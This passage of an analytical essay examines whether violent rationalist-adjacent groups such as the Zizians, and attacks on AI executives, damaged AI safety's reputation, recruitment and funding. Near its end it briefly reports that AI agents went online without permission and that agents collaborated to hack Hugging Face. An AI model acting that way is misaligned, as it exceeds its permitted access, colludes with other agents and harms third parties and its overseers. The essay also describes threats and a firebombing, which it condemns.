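| Byron | Says only the Zizians have "allegedly murdered anyone because of" such fears | Partly: "not all Rationalists hold these beliefs" |
| California Sun | Blames "AI safety" in the title | No |
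| Al-Sibai | Calls LaSota an "AI safety advocate" | Only in the text, which calls her views fringe |
| Leslie | Describes a group that came to despise mainstream rationalists | Yes, and thinks AI safety is worth working on |
| The Independent | Lists AI among the group's "radical beliefs" | Doesn't mention the field |
| New Humanist | Discusses a "fixation with superintelligent AI" among rationalists | Partly: says an offshoot "twisted this philosophy" |
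| Ngo | Includes "AI doomerism" in the group's ideology | No |

The headlines link the groups to AI safety most closely. The podcast's title blames AI safety, but Beam's own article said the killings seemed to come less from ideology than from revenge and mental health problems. Al-Sibai's headline suggests that LaSota was prominent in the field, but LaSota's known involvement consisted of donations, a workshop and a blog.

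Byron rightly objects to newspapers that attribute the violence to the members being transgender. But she gives fear of AI much the same role, although nothing reported from the court filings offers it as a motive. Her article also says that LessWrong had about 500 users in 2023, perhaps because 500 to 600 people answered a survey that year. That number makes the Zizians look more typical, since a dozen people would be more than 2 per cent of a community of 500 but are about 0.1 per cent of one of 10,000.

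New Humanist also describes Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the chief executive of an American health insurer, as affiliated with the online rationalist movement, though it acknowledges that his motives are unclear. If reading the same websites counts as affiliation, the label would fit many young men in technology.

### Threats and attacks against AI companies

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because a co-founder of Stop AI, a small protest group, had allegedly talked about harming OpenAI employees. Stop AI said that he had renounced non-violence and had assaulted a member who wouldn't give him access to the group's money. The group expelled him and warned the police and the AI companies. Weiss-Blatt's Techdirt article *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* calls the Zizians a "murder cult" that people who fear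 AI have already produced, but describes no contact between them and this man. Stop AI took its methods from climate groups such as Just Stop Oil. It was on poor terms with rationalists, and had called the head of the organisation that runs LessWrong a "pro-extinction murderer".

The most serious attack came on 10 April 2026, when somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas outside OpenAI's headquarters. According to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026), he had published six essays that year, including one about AI causing human extinction that praised people willing to kill for their ideas. He had also posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI. A moderator warned him after he wrote that it was "time to actually act". PauseAI says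 he was never one of its activists.

By June, police were looking for a possible accomplice, a young woman who had called the suspect's hotel to ask for a late checkout, according to San Francisco Chronicle records cited in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026). Journalists have reported links to his own essays and to PauseAI's server, but none to Leverage, MIRI, CFAR or the Zizians. He did share those groups' premise that the world is at stake. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* traces the attack to the same writings about extinction that helped inspire Altman to found OpenAI.

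Two days after the firebombing, police arrested two more people over gunfire near Altman's home. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* reproduces a statement from OpenAI that the gunfire had no connection with him. But The Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*, a partisan attack on the movement, counts it as a second attempt on Altman and part of a new wave of political violence. Without the gunfire, that wave includes only one attacker from that weekend.

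### What outsiders think

The groups can only have damaged AI safety's reputation among people who have heard of the field. Transformer quotes the co-founder of a programme for people who make media about AI safety as saying that the usual response to the field outside Silicon Valley and Washington is "Who are you guys?"

Polls offer little evidence of how the groups affected the credibility of AI safety. Pew Research Center found that 51 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in August 2024, and 50 per cent in June 2025, five months after the Vermont shooting. A 2026 NBC News poll cited by Transformer found that AI had a lower net favorability among American voters than ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. These polls measured feelings about AI, and a person can dislike AI and still think that people who predict extinction are cranks. To isolate the effect of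 the groups, a researcher could tell half of a sample about the Zizians and then ask everyone how much they trust warnings from AI safety experts. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

Opponents of AI safety were calling it a cult before the Zizian shoot-out. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen did so nineteen months earlier, in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He later helped found Leading the Future, a fund that has reported raising more than $75 million to support pro-AI candidates and campaign against those who want regulation. According to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), his side argues mainly that rules would slow innovation and could let China overtake the United States. Those arguments don't depend on anything Leverage or the Zizians did.

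Commentators have made more direct use of the groups. In *The Tech Boys' New Religions*, Malone News uses the Zizians to ask what will happen when people with such beliefs become rich enough to reshape society. Duncan (2026), a software engineer, argues in the essay *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* that the community's history of salvation stories and abusive experiments matters because its alumni now want the public to trust them about AI. In the polemic *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, Gyges (2026) writes that "These people shouldn't make policy" and objects to Yudkowsky's meeting with Senator Bernie Sanders.

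That meeting is some evidence against lasting political damage. In March 2026, fourteen months after the Vermont shooting, Sanders posted a video presenting Yudkowsky as one of the leading experts he had gone to Silicon Valley to consult. In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. On 30 November, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company was delaying work on its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve alignment.

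So warnings about AI have more political weight than they had before the killings became widely known. But the technology also changed. Texas Public Radio reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents in which their AI agents had gone online without permission, and that OpenAI's agents had worked together to hack the software platform Hugging Face. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in public and accused the companies of gambling with people's lives. Events like these could have raised the field's standing even while the groups were lowering it, and nobody can know how Congress would have treated the subject without the killings.

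### Recruits and money

There is less evidence about recruitment, because people who read about the Zizians and choose another career have no reason to tell anyone. One former CFAR employee warned against its workshops, but a single warning doesn't establish a trend. Coxon's case shows that the community still supplies people to the field. According to a newspaper profile cited in Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'*, he spent his formative years in London's rationalist circles before he moved to the United States.

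Another explanation for the field's narrow appeal, older than the scandals, is its insularity. For years the field preferred private meetings to publicity, partly for fear that talking about powerful AI would start a race to build it. In a survey from about 2024, seventeen prominent experts named insularity as one of the community's biggest mistakes. When campaigners against the AI race marched to Anthropic's office in March 2026, Transformer estimated the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. The movement has hardly tried to recruit the public, so it can't blame the Zizians for the public's absence.

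The groups may have affected who joins AI safety as well as how many people do. If steady people with other options are the most likely to be put off by such stories, those who still join will on average be more isolated and more eager for a cause, as many members of the troubled groups were. But a newcomer who has read about Leverage may know to refuse a six-hour session with her manager. There are no figures for either effect.

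The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, the same month as the first attack on Curtis Lind. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the largest donors to effective altruism and had pledged a great deal of money to AI safety. Any fall in donations afterwards would therefore be very hard to attribute to a small group that most donors had never heard of. No major funder seems to have announced that it was cutting AI safety grants because of the groups. Leverage is probably the clearest case of an organization losing money for such a reason, since it now caps most donations until the public understands its work better.

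### Distance, and what it costs

Prominent rationalists distanced themselves in public. Al-Sibai quotes what two of them told the New York Times. Yudkowsky said that early rationalists had thought it important to tolerate weird people, and that some of those people "turned out to be genuinely crazy". Salamon said that LaSota and her friends had come hoping to be main characters, and decided to be main characters anyway when the community didn't give them the part. She also criticised the community's own way of talking, saying that the idea that AI will either solve every problem or kill everybody is "already a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics".

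Salamon's statement is the more useful of the two because a community can change how it talks about AI. If the trouble came only from the people who turned up, the remedy would be to choose more carefully whom to let in.

PauseAI and Stop AI condemned the firebombing attack on Altman. Mowshowitz, a rationalist writer who thinks AI is likely to kill everybody, said political violence is never acceptable. Transformer observed that people in AI safety were quick to condemn the attack, while many strangers on Instagram cheered it. Mowshowitz thought the Instagram comments were scarier than any other reaction, and pointed out that they had nothing to do with extinction.

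Some organisations have removed material as well as issuing condemnations. After the Stop AI co-founder disappeared, the host of a podcast about AI risk deleted an episode in which the co-founder had said that a criminal record doesn't matter if everyone is about to die. He also took down a documentary he had made with the group. The host may have wanted to avoid spreading the man's ideas, but the recordings were also evidence of how somebody had reasoned his way towards violence. They survive partly because Weiss-Blatt had kept copies. A PauseAI moderator banned the Altman suspect and began to delete his messages, as was usual after a ban, but stopped on realising that investigators might need them.

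It is harder to tell how often people inside the field keep quiet. The best evidence of pressure to do so is Taylor's report in *Occupational Infohazards* that her account lost most of its votes after Alexander's comment. Readers may simply have found Alexander convincing, but anyone else with a story to tell could see that hers had lost votes.

Hostile press coverage adds to the pressure on insiders to keep quiet, because critics get most of their information from them. Someone who describes her breakdown on a forum to help colleagues may find it used four years later to open an essay against the whole field, and the next person may decide to say nothing. Cutting ties with the rationalists will not satisfy every critic either. Gyges treats the rest of AI safety as a smokescreen for the rationalists at its centre, and on that view an organisation that cuts ties with them only looks as if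 it has something to hide.

Yet the field has published a lot of criticism of itself. Salamon publicly admitted to hoarding information, and CFAR released a detailed account of its failures over Dill. Brennan, a rationalist, published the essay on dysfunctional groups in Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism. It is less clear whether anyone is responsible for noticing the next such group. In a comment on *Adele Lopez's Shortform*, someone who appears to be Salamon writes that she is unsure what role to take as she and CFAR return to public life, and that she doesn't want people to assume she will catch problems.

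### Does a group's conduct count against its ideas?

Few people can check an argument about machines that don't exist yet, so most have to rely on the judgement of people who have studied the subject. Rationalists asked for this trust partly by claiming that they had learned to think better than others. Some of them then came to believe in contagious demons, and CFAR kept inviting Dill to its events. People who were inclined to trust the community on AI therefore have reason to trust it less.

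Agreement among its members is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose fifty people who share employers, houses and friends all expect powerful AI within ten years. If one persuasive colleague convinced most of them, as Taylor says happened at the start of 2017, their fifty estimates are little better evidence than his alone. I think this is the strongest form of the charge, and it would hold even if nobody had been harmed.

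The reply to this criticism is that a group's conduct doesn't show whether its premises are true. Isaac Newton spent years on alchemy, but he was right about how planets move. The editor of Talking Points Memo considers the popular versions of rationalism and effective altruism absurd, and says that their prominence among people who fear AI "gives me a lot of pause". But he adds that this doesn't justify concluding that AI is fine.

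Both sides can be partly right, because the groups are evidence against AI risk only if communities that are wrong about AI are more likely to produce them. A reader might put the chance that AI will endanger humanity at 10 per cent. If she thinks a community that is wrong about AI is twice as likely to produce abusive groups as one that is right, learning of the groups should lower her estimate to about 5 per cent, which would still be alarming. If she thinks the two are equally likely to produce them, her estimate should not change. The second assumption looks closer to the truth, because ten-hour conversations about people's motives, a leader nobody could contradict and members with nowhere else to go would have done the same damage whether or not AI is dangerous.

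Some evidence of AI risk comes from outside Berkeley's rationalist community. In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who built their reputations independently of LessWrong, through the research that produced today's AI. Anybody can also examine the evidence from the agents that hacked Hugging Face. Weiss-Blatt argues in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that journalists should say when talk of AI risk comes from rationalists or effective altruists. This is reasonable, since readers could then tell which warnings are independent.

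The Dossier makes a different accusation, that the premises themselves lead to violence. It asks what moral framework allows people to stop at writing opinion pieces if AI really threatens everybody. It grants that the movement's condemnations seem sincere but says no prominent figure has answered the question.

Yudkowsky's ethical injunctions had already addressed in 2008 whether preventing a catastrophe could justify murder. Mowshowitz also makes the practical argument that nothing would hurt the cause more than murder. The same question arises with any great danger. People who think climate change will kill millions usually conclude that murder is wrong, and they don't have to believe the climate is safe to do so.

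But The Dossier identifies a real problem, since a frightened young man may hear the prediction of extinction long before he hears the arguments against taking action by himself. Mowshowitz expects it will become harder to tell people how bad the situation is without encouraging threats or attempts at violence. PauseAI responds by offering petitions and lawful protest, because it thinks people with no peaceful outlet are more likely to act alone.
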